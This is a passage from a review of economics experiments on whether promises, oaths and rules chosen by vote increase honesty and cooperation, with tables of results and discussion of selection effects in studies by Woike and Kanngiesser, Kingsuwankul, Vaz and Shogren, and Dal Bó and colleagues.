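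Every student had to make a promise, and the experiment compares the same people with and without one, so selection is not a problem here. Students could choose how much to promise, but not whether to fill in the form. In that respect, their promises are closer to assigned obligations than those in the other experiments in this section.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because everyone played the three games in the same order. The students may have returned more in the later games because they had become used to the task, or because filling in the form made them think about a fair share. The rise in the amount returned after a private promise was also borderline, significant in one statistical test but not in another.

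Only 53 per cent of students kept their promise, whether it was private or public. Those with public promises fell short by 11 tokens on average, compared with 3 for those with private promises. Some probably promised more than they meant to return, to get more from the sender. When the promise was public, participants who had behaved selfishly in an earlier task returned 21 tokens fewer than the sender had passed them, compared with only 3 fewer when it was private.

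### Promises that pay

When a promise is free to make, dishonest people are more willing to make it than honest people, because they won't feel bound by it. Woike and Kanngiesser reduced this selection effect with the offer described earlier, of 5 cents outright or 15 cents with a promise to give 5 back. The 568 participants in this first study were American online workers. Some got the same offer without the word "promise", and others could take 15 cents and return whatever they liked.

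| Condition | Took 15 cents | Later gave back at least 5 cents, among those who took 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Typed "I promise" | 84% | 95% |
| Clicked on a promise | 88% | 94% |
| Accepted a request to pay back 5 cents | 92% | 74% |
| Free to return any amount | 94% | 33% |

Woike and Kanngiesser then asked other people to predict these results and paid them for accuracy. These predictors expected 58 per cent of those who typed a promise to keep it, but 95 per cent did. Pessimism about human nature alone does not explain the gap, because they expected 30 per cent of the people who were free to return any amount to give money back, close to the actual 33 per cent. If people also underestimate promises this much in social dilemmas, conditional cooperators may hold back from working with partners who would have kept their word.

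Five cents is very little to give up, but a second study also tested larger amounts. Some participants chose between taking 50 cents and taking 2 dollars with a promise to return 1 dollar. Among those who passed comprehension checks, 89 per cent kept the promise, compared with 98 per cent when the amounts were a tenth as large. Other people predicted that 59 and 53 per cent would keep it, respectively.

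Participants in these studies saw a reminder of their promise just before they decided what to return, which may have made the promise awkward to break. A third study, with 1,001 people, dropped the reminder. Half the participants played a private guessing game in which a correct guess released them from paying, so the researchers couldn't tell who had cheated. Among those who passed the checks, 73 per cent of promisers still paid, compared with 34 per cent of those who had not promised. People also paid more often when the money went to another worker than when it went to the experimenter, so they were probably not mainly deferring to the experimenter's authority.

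The method also works outside the laboratory. In *Promises on the go*, Kanngiesser, Serko and Woike (2023) gave 204 students outside a German university cafeteria a choice between 1 euro and 4 euros. Students who took the 4 euros either promised to leave 2 of them in a box at the exit or were free to leave any amount. Nobody could link an envelope in the box to a student, and the recruiters couldn't see the box. Of the students who had promised, 63 per cent returned at least 2 euros, compared with 22 per cent of those who were free to leave any amount.

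A second experiment, with 202 students, required more effort. Those who took 3 euros and a stamp had to post a card within a week. Of the students who promised to do so, 54 per cent posted it on time, compared with 52 per cent of those who agreed in a sentence without the word "promise". The word had made a difference of about 20 percentage points in the online experiment but made almost none here. Agreeing to a definite request may already count as giving one's word.

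### Pledges in groups

When a whole group faces a dilemma, a promise can also change what the others do. In *Binding Contracts, Non-Binding Promises and Social Feedback*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2020) had 90 students in Zurich play in groups of five for ten rounds, then ten more under different rules. In each round, a player divided 100 units between a harmful investment and a harmless one. The harmful investment earned 35 per cent, but every unit put into it reduced each member's earnings by 0.02 units in that round and every later one. The harmless investment earned 5 per cent. A player always earned more by choosing the harmful investment, but a group that used only the harmless one earned 1,050 units per member over ten rounds, compared with 800 if everyone used the harmful one.

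In one condition, players could promise to put everything into the harmless investment in every round. The experimenters wrote the promise, each player could decline it, and the group could see on screen who had made it. Slightly more than half the players promised. They put an average of 44 units into the harmless investment, while those who declined averaged 25. Players in groups without the option to promise averaged 26.

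In the first round, people who made promises invested about 20 units more than people in groups without promises, but their investments fell faster and were no higher than anyone else's by the last three rounds. This was partly because players cut back when others had done more harm in the previous round. A promise to cooperate in every round is also more demanding than a promise to return a coin, because the promiser has to keep investing while watching others break their promises.

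Another condition offered a binding contract that took effect only if all five members signed it. A quarter of players refused, which blocked it in eight of the twelve groups. In those groups, people who had signed were no more cooperative afterwards than people who had refused. A selfish person has good reason to sign a contract that binds everyone, so signing is weak evidence that someone will cooperate voluntarily. Experimenters therefore can't assume that people who accept an obligation are always more cooperative than those who refuse, because that depends on what they give up by accepting.

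In a second experiment, Przepiorka and Diekmann let players rate each other's investments. The ratings raised cooperation when the whole group could see them, but had no effect when only the recipient could. Being answerable to the group may therefore help, although promises still faded when they were displayed to the group.

Pledges worked better in an experiment by Koessler, Page and Dulleck (2021), which Goeschl and Soldà (2023) summarise in *(Un)Trustworthy Pledges and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. Participants could choose whether to sign a pledge to contribute 75 per cent of their money, an amount set by the experimenters. The pledge was popular, which limits how far the result could reflect signers already being more cooperative. A version that people could break worked as well as a binding one.

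Goeschl and Soldà studied how people respond to someone else's pledge. They had 795 online participants play a trust game, then put them in groups of three who shared a pot of 60 tokens. In each of five rounds, all the members announced how many tokens they intended to take and then took what they liked. Each group included one person who had been a receiver in the trust game, with the chance to promise to cooperate. In some groups, the researchers told the other two whether that person had made a promise and kept it.

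The other two cooperated more when they knew that their partner had kept a promise, and they responded more cooperatively to the same pledge from such a person. They cooperated no less when they knew that their partner had broken a promise than when they had no such information. The pledge worked as a signal of what to expect, and it worked better when people had reason to believe it. The experiment doesn't show whether pledging changed the pledgers, because every group made pledges.

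### How much survives without selection

Selection also occurs outside experiments. Kanngiesser and colleagues cite a field study by Koessler, Torgler and others (2019) in which taxpayers who promised to pay on time had already been more punctual than those who didn't promise. Comparing everyone who had the chance to promise with everyone who didn't have that chance removes this problem. The next table makes this comparison for the experiments that report the necessary figures. It counts people who turned down the larger sum as having returned nothing.

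| Experiment and outcome | People who promised | Everyone who could promise | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Dufwenberg: rolled the die | 79% | 57% | 34% (no messages) |
| Woike and Kanngiesser: gave back 5 cents | 95% | 80% | 31% (free to return any amount) |
| Kanngiesser and colleagues: gave back 2 euros | 63% | 48% | 19% (free to return any amount) |
| Kanngiesser and colleagues: posted the card | 54% | 48% | 46% (agreed without the word "promise") |
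| Przepiorka and Diekmann: share put into the harmless investment | 44% | 35% | 26% (no promises) |

The paid promises still have a clear effect if we assume that everyone who declined to promise online would have kept all the money. On that assumption, 80 per cent of the whole group gave back 5 cents, compared with 31 per cent of those who were free to return any amount. The cafeteria result also holds after the same correction. Vanberg's comparison doesn't need it, because everyone compared had made a promise.

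The pledge result from Zurich is much less certain. The difference between 35 and 26 per cent could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that offering a promise helped the group. But the averages don't fit well with the explanation that the promisers were just people who would have invested more anyway. If they would have invested 44 units without the offer, the others would have had to invest only about 6 to bring the overall average down to 26. With the offer, the others invested 25.

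In Charness and Dufwenberg's die-rolling game, selection can't explain why cooperation was higher when B could write to A. But the comparison is between sending messages and having no contact, and Ismayilov and Potters found that messages without promises worked just as well as promises in their trust game. Some of the increase in cooperation may therefore come from contact between the players.

The paid promises have a different limitation, which is that the promisers had a particular sum to return, while people who were free to return any amount did not. When the online offer was worded as a request, about 68 per cent of everyone who received it gave back 5 cents. Most of the gap between 31 and 80 per cent therefore seems to come from accepting a definite request rather than from the word "promise".

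None of these experiments included a group that was given the larger sum and told to return part of it, with no option to decline. In the traffic light experiments, more than half of people followed a rule they had not chosen, even though it helped nobody, so an instruction to return 5 cents might have worked nearly as well as a promise. The promise experiments show that chosen obligations can change behaviour, but they can't show that this happens because people chose them.

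### Volunteered and prompted promises

Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven's (2010) study of a television game show, in which contestants could cooperate with each other for high stakes, comes closer to testing the effect of choice. According to Kanngiesser and colleagues, contestants cooperated more after commitments they had volunteered than after commitments someone had prompted them to make. Taken at face value, this suggests that promises are more reliable when people volunteer them.

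Selection could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 60 of 100 contestants intend to share the prize and that promising changes nobody's behaviour. If 50 contestants volunteer a promise and 45 of them intend to share, 90 per cent of the volunteered promises will be kept. If the host instead asks all 100 for a promise, few will refuse in front of the person whose trust they need, and if everyone promises, only 60 per cent of the promises will be kept.

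A prompted promise is still partly chosen, because a contestant can dodge the question. To test whether prompting weakens promises, the host would have to question a random half of the contestants before any of them had spoken. Researchers could then compare everyone who was questioned with everyone else, including those who never promised anything.

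## Mandatory and voluntary oaths compared

Experimenters have compared assigned and chosen obligations more directly with oaths than with promises. Outside the laboratory, Kingsuwankul notes that Australia recently introduced an oath for bankers very similar to the mandatory Dutch one, but made it voluntary.

### Why choosing might bind people more

The psychologist Charles Kiesler's theory of commitment (1971) gives a reason to expect a voluntary oath to work better than a mandatory one. On this theory, people's actions commit them to similar behaviour later, and more strongly if they feel they acted freely. Someone who signs a petition of her own accord may go on to act like a supporter, whereas someone whose boss makes her sign can tell herself that she doesn't really support it.

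In *Cooperation under oath*, Vaz and Shogren (2023) describe an oath as a small preparatory act, like a salesman getting a foot in the door. They cite a 1966 study by Freedman and Fraser, in which women who had agreed to answer a few questions about soap were more likely to later let a group of men into their homes to list the products they owned. All the women were free to refuse the questions, so the study doesn't show whether having a choice mattered.

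Psychologists have more often tested the role of choice by getting students to argue against their own views. A student who opposes higher tuition fees, for example, writes an essay in favour of them. Experimenters remind some students that writing the essay is voluntary and tell others to write it. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, acting against one's beliefs is uncomfortable, and people relieve the discomfort by changing their beliefs to fit what they did. Students who feel that they chose to write can't blame the experimenter, so the theory predicts that their views will move further towards the essay's position.

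Many of the experiments that supported this prediction were very small. Croyle and Cooper's 1983 experiment had ten students in each condition and found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, several times what is typical in social psychology. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a revised version of that experiment with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the students wrote about tuition fees.

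Of these students, 1,891 wrote the unwelcome essay after a reminder that they had a choice, and 1,725 wrote it after an instruction. The two groups' attitudes afterwards did not differ significantly. Earlier reviews had estimated the effect of choice at 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations, and with this many students the experiment would probably have detected an effect well under half that size. Students who wrote the unwelcome essay did differ in attitude from another 1,282 who wrote on a neutral topic. Arguing for a position seems to change people's views, whether or not they are reminded that they could have refused.

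Selection may explain some of the older results. Vaidis and colleagues mention a computer-run experiment from 1990 in which about a quarter of participants refused to write. If the strongest opponents refuse when given a choice, the remaining students will have milder views on average, even if the essay changes nobody's mind. The new experiment had students speak to an experimenter before they wrote, to keep refusals down. In addition, 37 of the laboratories measured attitudes at least a week earlier.

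The replication is only indirect evidence about oaths. It measured what students thought after a single act, whereas people who take an oath have to keep it later, when breaking it would benefit them. A reminder that participation is voluntary may also be too mild a form of choice to have an effect. But the result removes a general reason for assuming that choice strengthens an obligation, so evidence that it does so for oaths has to come from experiments that compare mandatory and voluntary oaths directly.

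### Producing wealth and taking it

Davis and Jaber-Lopez compared mandatory and voluntary oaths in a game where people could produce, protect and take wealth. People were more productive when everyone had to sign the oath than when there was no oath. When signing was voluntary, those who signed behaved much like people who had been made to sign. Those who refused turned to unproductive behaviour, which cancelled out the oath's benefit for the group.

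The mandatory oath was therefore the better policy in this game, because it also covered the people who would have refused.

The similarity between the two sets of signers is surprising because the people who had to sign included some who would have refused if they could. Suppose that 70 of 100 people are willing to sign and produce 80 units each under the oath, while the other 30 produce 40 each even when made to sign. The volunteers would then average 80 units and the people made to sign 68. If the two averages really were about the same, one explanation is that the mandatory oath made reluctant people nearly as productive as willing ones, which would be good evidence that assigned obligations can work.

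Other explanations are possible. Few people may have refused, in which case leaving them out would hardly change the average. The refusers may also have held the volunteers back, because someone who expects others to take her wealth has less reason to produce it and more reason to guard it. If so, volunteers who played only with each other might have been more productive than the people made to sign, and the comparison would hide a benefit of choosing.

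### Lying in groups of three

Kingsuwankul's experiment on lying involved 712 people in Lyon. Each participant watched a video of a die roll and reported the number. Reporting a one to five paid that many tokens and reporting a six paid nothing, so anyone who hadn't seen a five could earn more by lying. The computer had chosen the video, so the researcher knew who had lied.

Participants did this first alone, then in groups of three, then alone again. Group members all saw the same roll and could chat anonymously for up to five minutes before each reported a number privately. In some sessions, each person's earnings in the group stage depended only on their own report. In others, nobody earned anything in that stage unless all three reported the same number.

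Before learning about the group stage, some participants had to type out an oath to be honest for the rest of the experiment. Others could take or refuse the same oath, and the researcher assured them that refusing would have no consequences and that he would not tell the others. Those who refused typed a different sentence so that their neighbours wouldn't notice they had stopped typing. The remaining participants saw no oath.

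The following figures are the share of people who lied in the group stage, excluding groups that saw a five because they had nothing to gain by lying.

| | No oath | Mandatory oath | Voluntary oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings independent | 92% | 74% | 53% |
| Earnings dependent on matching reports | 94% | 84% | 66% |

The mandatory oath reduced lying by 18 percentage points when earnings were independent. When they were dependent, the reduction was 9 points, which could easily be due to chance. Making the oath voluntary reduced lying by about 20 more points in both cases, although the evidence is weaker for dependent earnings.

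The voluntary figures include everyone who was offered the oath, and only 71 per cent took it, so the advantage of the voluntary oath can't come from leaving out the people who refused. Those who took it must also have lied much less often than the table shows for the whole group. With independent earnings, 73 per cent signed. If those who refused lied as often as people who had no oath, only about 39 per cent of the signers lied, compared with 74 per cent of people who had to sign. Some of this gap reflects selection, because people who had been honest when alone were more likely to sign.

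A mandatory oath also leaves some room for evasion. The computer checked only that participants had typed certain key words, and three people across the experiment changed the oath's meaning. One of them promised to be honest but added "may be".

### Participants from different years

The main weakness of the comparison is that Kingsuwankul did not assign people at random to the mandatory and voluntary oaths. He ran the group sessions with a mandatory oath or no oath in late 2021, and those with a voluntary oath in spring 2024. The later participants were already more honest before they heard of any oath. When they first reported a roll alone, 30 to 32 per cent lied, compared with 48 to 52 per cent of the earlier participants.

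Kingsuwankul adjusts for this difference, along with age, gender, field of study and attitude to risk, and the voluntary oath still reduces lying by about 18 points more than the mandatory one. He also analyses people who were honest in the first stage separately from those who lied. His estimates imply these rates of lying in groups:

| First stage, and earnings in the group | No oath | Mandatory oath | Voluntary oath |
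|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, independent | 84% | 60% | 40% |
| Lied, independent | 100% | 86% | 84% |
| Honest, dependent | 90% | 81% | 61% |
| Lied, dependent | 98% | 88% | 76% |

Among people who had been honest when alone, the voluntary oath reduced lying by about 20 points more than the mandatory one. Among those who had lied when alone, the two oaths had almost the same effect when earnings were independent. When earnings were dependent, their effects differed by 12 points, but this could be due to chance.

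These figures allow a rough check on how much of the voluntary oath's advantage comes from having more participants who were already honest. If half the people under each oath had been honest in the first stage, lying with independent earnings would have been 73 per cent under the mandatory oath and 62 per cent under the voluntary one, which shrinks the gap from 21 points to 11. With dependent earnings, the gap shrinks only from 19 points to 16. Kingsuwankul's adjustment leaves a larger gap in the independent case, probably because it gives initial honesty the same effect under every kind of oath, whereas in the table the effect is larger under the voluntary one.

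Even comparing people who behaved alike in the first stage doesn't fully solve the problem, because one report is a crude measure of honesty. Those counted as honest included people who had seen a five and had no reason to lie. If the 2024 students were more honest in general, those who told the truth once were probably also more reliable than their 2021 counterparts. That could make choice appear to help initially honest people, the group in which Kingsuwankul found a benefit. Randomly assigning participants to a mandatory or a voluntary oath during the same weeks would settle the matter.

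### What group members knew and said

Participants under the mandatory oath knew that everyone else had sworn it too, while those offered the voluntary oath had to guess who had signed. If knowing that everyone is under the same oath makes people more honest, this difference favoured the mandatory oath, and the experiment understates the advantage of the voluntary one.

But members could also tell each other in the chat that they had signed. Choosing to take an oath reveals more about a person's intentions than taking a mandatory one, so signalling may have made the voluntary oath more effective after all. The chats were mostly about making money and about honesty, including whether to respect the oath. A researcher could separate these influences by telling both kinds of group exactly who had sworn and not letting them chat.

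Talking seems to have encouraged lying. When earnings were independent, all three members told the same lie in 81 per cent of groups with no oath, 50 per cent with a mandatory oath and 23 per cent with a voluntary one. Kingsuwankul also had some people take the mandatory oath and do the task alone. He compared the reports of people who had seen the same roll, and none of these 33 sets consisted entirely of liars. However, he ran these sessions in 2024, so the difference between 50 per cent and none could again be partly due to more honest participants.

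The oath also covered the final stage, when people were alone again, but its effect did not last. In that stage, people who had lied in groups with dependent earnings were less likely to lie than those who had lied in groups with independent earnings. Kingsuwankul suggests that those with dependent earnings had lied under pressure from their partners, while the others had come to see lying as acceptable.

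### When honesty costs the group money

When each person's earnings depend on what the others report, lying together is a form of cooperation. Suppose three people see a two. If they all report a five, each earns 5 tokens, and if they all tell the truth, each earns 2. If two report a five and the third tells the truth, nobody earns anything. The honest member keeps her oath, but each of her partners earns 5 tokens less than if she had lied too.

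| Groups with dependent earnings | No oath | Mandatory oath | Voluntary oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| All told the truth | 6% | 16% | 29% |
| All told the same lie | 94% | 84% | 59% |
| Reports did not match | 0% | 0% | 12% |

Under the voluntary oath, 12 per cent of groups failed to match and earned nothing, which never happened in the other conditions. Almost everyone who lied reported a five. If the groups that told the truth had seen a roll worth 2 tokens on average, members would have earned the least under the voluntary oath, about 3.5 tokens each, compared with about 4.5 under the mandatory oath and 4.8 without an oath.

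A group that agrees to lie is taking money from the experimenter, much as colleagues might agree to pad their expenses. An oath that breaks up such an agreement may benefit society while making the colleagues less cooperative with each other, so a fall in lying isn't evidence of a rise in cooperation. The game also wasn't a social dilemma, since a member who expected her partners to report a five earned most by reporting a five as well.

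When partners' earnings are independent, a liar gains at the experimenter's expense without helping or harming her partners, so the results don't measure cooperation in that case either. They show how well people keep an oath when they can earn more by breaking it and their partners may be breaking it too.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Davis and Jaber-Lopez found that people who signed the oath behaved alike whether or not they had a choice, and that requiring the oath was better for the group. In the Lyon experiment, people lied less when the oath was offered than when it was required, even counting those who refused. The findings differ partly because the comparison of signers leaves out refusers, while the Lyon figures include them. But the results still conflict with refusers included, because the voluntary oath's benefits disappeared in Davis and Jaber-Lopez's experiment and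 exceeded those of the mandatory oath in Lyon.

How refusers affect other people could explain much of this. In the property game, someone who refuses the oath can take what others have produced, so a few refusers can do a lot of damage. In Lyon, a refuser with independent earnings could lie without costing her partners anything. Offering an oath could therefore work worse than requiring it in the property game and better in Lyon, even if choosing to take the oath strengthened its effect equally in both.

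People may also have faced different pressures to keep or break the oaths. In the property game, breaking the oath hurt other participants, and people who had to sign might have kept it out of concern for them. In Lyon, breaking it hurt the experimenter, and partners whose earnings depended on each other had a reason to want it broken. Resisting that pressure might require a stronger sense of obligation, which choosing the oath might provide. But if this were the whole explanation, the voluntary oath should have had a larger advantage when partners' earnings depended on each other, and its advantage was about the same whether they did or not.

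The disagreement may also have nothing to do with choice. About 10 points of the voluntary oath's advantage when earnings were independent may come from the 2024 participants being more honest, and unmeasured differences between the years could explain more of it. Neither experiment randomly overrode participants' choices to separate the effect of choosing an oath from differences between the people who choose one and those who don't.

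The Lyon result is evidence that choice can matter, but it isn't strong enough to show that assigned oaths are generally weaker. The mandatory oath worked in the property game, which is closer to the kind of cooperation at issue here. But that game gives no clear estimate of the effect of choosing, because the volunteers were self-selected.

### Oaths in cooperation games

Other experiments have tested oaths in social dilemmas, but only voluntary ones. They show how an oath can affect cooperation and whether it has to mention cooperation to have that effect.

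In *Leveraging the Honor Code*, Hergueux, Jacquemet and colleagues had people take an oath of honesty before a public goods game, and found that it increased cooperation by 33 per cent. This seems odd at first, because people can refuse to contribute without lying. They argue that the oath leads people to hold themselves to a higher standard of integrity. They found that people under oath decided faster and spent less time thinking about free-riding, and concluded that the oath had not changed how much people wanted to cooperate.

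According to Vaz and Shogren, later work by Hergueux and others found that the honesty oath mainly affected people who usually contribute a bit less than they expect others to. Under oath, they were more likely to match the average. Committed free-riders and people who always contribute did not change. Such an oath may therefore do little for a group with many free-riders, but it could slow the decline in contributions when conditional cooperators keep giving slightly less than they expect from others.

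An honesty oath is more obviously useful when cooperation depends on what people tell each other. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) drew on commitment theory and asked players to voluntarily sign an oath to tell the truth before a game in which they did best by coordinating their choices. One player could send the other a free, non-binding message. The oath did not mention cooperation, but it made messages more truthful and led receivers to trust them more. This made it easier for players to coordinate, and coordination increased by nearly 50 per cent.

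### Swearing to help others

Vaz and Shogren tested an oath that concerns other people directly, "to help others at all times", in a prisoner's dilemma played once. They recruited 858 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. If both players cooperated, each earned $5.50, and if both defected, each earned $3. If only one defected, the defector earned $8 and the other player earned $0.50.

In each pair with an oath, the experimenters invited only one player to take it, before that player knew what the game was. The other player learned whether their partner had sworn. Refusing carried no penalty, but 90 per cent of those invited agreed, so selection could have only a small effect on the results.

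When both players chose at the same time, 51 per cent of people in pairs with no oath cooperated. Among those who took the oath to help others, 62 per cent cooperated. Among everyone invited to take it, 59 per cent cooperated, and the increase from 51 per cent could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is better for the version in which one player moved first and the other responded. Invited players who moved first cooperated 61 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for first movers in pairs with no oath. Second movers had to say what they would do if their partner cooperated and if their partner defected, so their answers didn't depend on guessing what the partner would do.

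| Second mover's plan | No oath | Invited to take the oath |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate only if the partner did | 41% | 66% |
| Always defect | 39% | 15% |
| Always cooperate | 11% | 15% |
| Cooperate only if the partner defected | 9% | 3% |

These figures include people who refused the oath, so selection can't explain the change. The share who would defect whatever their partner did fell by more than half, and the share who would return cooperation rose by about as much. Vaz and Shogren conclude that the oath changed people's preferences, not just their optimism about their partners.

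This is a larger claim than Hergueux and colleagues make for the honesty oath, and the wording might explain the difference. "To help others" is close to an instruction to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. It also shows what the experimenter wants, so some players who switched plans may have wanted to please the experimenter without caring any more about their partner.

Vaz and Shogren also tried an honesty oath, in the version where both players chose at once, and reported that it had no effect on cooperation. They take this as evidence that the oath's wording matters and that being under oath is not enough. But all 70 people invited to take the honesty oath agreed, and 59 per cent of them cooperated, the same rate as among everyone invited to take the oath to help others. The two oaths look different only when the people who refused the second one are left out. The experiment gives no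 good reason to think that one oath worked better than the other.

### Partners who hear the oath

Being told that a partner had sworn to help others made little difference to whether people cooperated. When both players chose at once, 50 per cent of people whose partner had taken the oath cooperated, almost exactly the same as in pairs with no oath. When people moved first, they cooperated 51 per cent of the time if they knew their partner had sworn, compared with 46 per cent without an oath, but this difference could be due to chance.

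They would have had good reason to cooperate more when moving first. Among second movers who had taken the oath, 81 per cent said they would return cooperation, including those who would cooperate in any case, compared with 53 per cent in pairs with no oath. A first mover who cooperated could therefore expect to earn about 4.55 dollars with a partner under oath and 3.14 in a pair with no oath. If people underestimate how well others keep oaths, as they did with the promises to return money, the oath will change the behaviour of the person who takes it without reassuring the partner.

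Because almost everyone agreed to the oath, a partner's agreement was only a weak signal that they were more cooperative than other people. A more demanding or less popular oath might be a better signal, though more people would refuse it.

However, high acceptance would make this oath a good way to test whether choice matters. An experimenter could require half the players to swear to help others and invite the other half to do so. Selection could then explain a gap of at most about 10 percentage points between those who were required to swear and those who agreed. The experimenter would have to give both groups' partners the same information about who had sworn.

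## Imposed rules and rules chosen by vote compared

The oath experiments could not fully separate the effect of choosing an oath from differences between the people they compared. Some voting experiments come closer to doing so, because chance decides whether people's votes count. They provide the strongest evidence that choice matters, although participants choose a rule for a whole group rather than an obligation of their own.

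The idea that people respect rules more when they have had a say in them goes back at least to 1835, when Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that consulting the people adds greatly to a law's authority (quoted in Markussen and Tyran, 2023, *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*). Field observations fit this idea. In Pranab Bardhan's study of irrigation in south India, farmers were less likely to break water rules they had made themselves. But farmers who manage to agree on rules may already be more cooperative, and they may also write rules that are easier to keep.

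### A vote on changing the game

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman had 276 students at Brown University play in groups of four. The students first played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a randomly chosen member of their group. Cooperation fell from 32 per cent in the first round to 7 per cent in the tenth. The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected on a cooperating partner during the next ten rounds. The table shows what a player earned in points, with 50 points worth a dollar.

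| Player's choice and partner's choice | Without the fine | With the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 10 | 10 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 60 | 48 |
| Both defect | 40 | 40 |

With the fine, a player who is certain that her partner will cooperate earns more by cooperating too. If she is less certain and puts the probability at $p$, cooperating pays better only if

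$$50p + 10(1-p) > 48p + 40(1-p),$$

which requires $p$ to be above 30/32, or about 94 per cent. A player who cares only about money therefore has a reason to cooperate only if she trusts her partner almost completely.

The computer then either followed or overrode each group's votes at random, and broke any ties. Players learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, but not how many people had voted for it. Overall, 53 per cent voted for the fine. The next table gives the share of players who cooperated in the first round after the vote.

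| | Fine, chosen by vote | Fine, imposed by computer | No fine, chosen by vote | No fine, imposed by computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Voted against the fine | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| Everyone | 72% | 50% | 18% | 15% |

Players cooperated 22 percentage points more under a fine that their group had chosen than under one that the computer had imposed. Part of this difference is due to selection, because supporters of the fine cooperated more in both cases and made up 76 per cent of players in groups that voted it in, compared with 52 per cent of players who had it imposed. If the imposed groups had also contained 76 per cent supporters, with supporters and opponents behaving as they did, cooperation there would have been 54 per cent instead of 50. Selection therefore accounts for about 4 of the 22 points, leaving 18.

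The imposed fine was effective too. The researchers broke down the 55-point difference between groups that voted the fine in and groups that voted it down, attributing 4 points to selection, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the group having chosen it. The figures in their table give 35 and 15 for the last two, but in both versions the effect of the fine itself is more than twice the effect of choosing it.

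Even in groups that had chosen the fine, defectors could expect to earn more at first. With 72 per cent of players cooperating, a cooperator could expect about 39 points and a defector about 46. The cooperators may have been too optimistic about their partners, hoped to start a run of cooperation that would earn them more later, or cared about something besides money.

### Whether to let groups vote

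Someone deciding whether to impose the fine or put it to a vote needs a different comparison, because groups can vote the fine down. Of the 38 groups whose votes counted, 20 ended up without it. Across all 38, 43 per cent of players cooperated in the first round after the vote, compared with 50 per cent of players who had the fine imposed. Over all ten rounds, cooperation averaged 37 per cent in the groups whose votes counted and 33 per cent in those with an imposed fine.

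Letting groups vote had no clear overall advantage. A fine worked better when groups chose it than when it was imposed, but the groups that rejected it cancelled out much of the benefit, as happened with the optional oath in the property game.

### Supporters and opponents

In the first round after the vote, supporters of the fine cooperated 24 points more when their group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, while opponents cooperated about equally in both cases. However, only 17 opponents were in groups that adopted the fine by vote, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 20 points on them in either direction.

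The effect lasted among supporters. After the researchers adjusted for how players' partners had voted, supporters cooperated 20 to 32 points more under a chosen fine in each of the ten rounds. These estimates are imprecise because members of a group influence one another, and three of the ten were not significant even at the 10 per cent level.

From the third to the sixth round, opponents also cooperated about 30 points more under a chosen fine, partly because they kept meeting supporters, who were cooperating more. A vote can therefore change how the losing side behaves, even if losing does not make them feel more bound.

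Groups with tied votes allow another check, since only chance determined whether they got the fine and whether it came through the vote or from the computer. Over ten rounds, players in these groups cooperated 52 per cent of the time when the vote had counted and 44 per cent when the computer had imposed the fine. But this comparison includes only six groups of one kind and five of the other.

### What players learn from a vote

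The extra sessions that Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman ran with 148 students in 2009 show how much of the effect could come from signalling.

Supporters on whom the fine was imposed cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time if they knew that at least two members wanted it, and 64 per cent if they knew that at most two did. Supporters whose group had chosen the fine cooperated 82 per cent of the time. Information about the votes therefore seems to explain at most about 5 of the 24 points.

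This evidence is good but has two weaknesses. Only 14 supporters learned that at most two members had wanted the fine, and the figure of 82 per cent comes from students who took part three years earlier. The two sets were very similar before the fine, though. They cooperated 18 and 17 per cent of the time in the first ten rounds, and 53 and 55 per cent of them voted for the fine.

The researchers also argued that drawing conclusions from a vote takes some sophistication, so information should influence sophisticated players most. They found the opposite when they measured sophistication by mathematics scores. Supporters with high scores cooperated 77 per cent of the time whether the fine was chosen or imposed, while those with low scores cooperated 86 per cent of the time under a chosen fine and 38 per cent under an imposed one. But a second measure, based on a number-guessing game, showed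 no such pattern.

The two groups may also have had different expectations about whether others would cooperate, even though the extra sessions gave them the same information about votes. Suppose two groups have the same fine and the same votes, but only one got the fine because of its votes. Members of that group may take its decision as a sign that everyone will now cooperate, while members of the other may see the fine as an accident. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman suggest that a chosen fine may help people coordinate in this way.

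### Correcting for the mix of voters

To see how the reweighting method of Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei removes selection, suppose that half of all people support a rule. Under the rule, supporters cooperate 90 per cent of the time and opponents 30 per cent, whether the rule was imposed or chosen by vote. Two-thirds of the people in groups that vote the rule in are supporters, so these groups average 70 per cent cooperation. Groups that have the rule imposed are half supporters, so they average 60 per cent. The 10-point gap is entirely due to selection. To remove it, the researcher averages the 90 and 30 per cent observed in the voting groups as if half the members were supporters, which gives 60 per cent, the same as in the imposed groups.

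In general, the estimated effect of voting is

$$\big[s\,c_Y + (1-s)\,c_N\big] - c_I,$$

where $s$ is the share of supporters in the whole population, $c_Y$ and $c_N$ are the average cooperation of supporters and opponents in groups that voted the rule in, and $c_I$ is the average where someone else imposed it.

Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei applied this correction to the Brown data, including the 2009 sessions. In groups that chose the fine, supporters cooperated 80 per cent of the time and opponents 40 per cent. With 53 per cent supporters, the weighted average is 61 per cent, compared with 48 per cent under an imposed fine. The effect of choosing is therefore 13 points, compared with an uncorrected gap of 22. This effect is statistically significant, but falls just short of the usual standard when the information sessions are excluded.

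The 13 points here and the 18 points calculated above are both free of selection, but they describe different sets of people. The 18 points apply to groups in which three quarters of members support the fine, and the 13 points apply to a population in which about half do. Choosing the fine by vote mainly influenced its supporters, so the average effect of the vote is larger where there are more of them.

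The new calculation mostly uses data from the same players, so it is not an independent confirmation. The players with an imposed fine had also voted, so some of the effect could still come from resentment at being overridden.

### A task that doesn't depend on others

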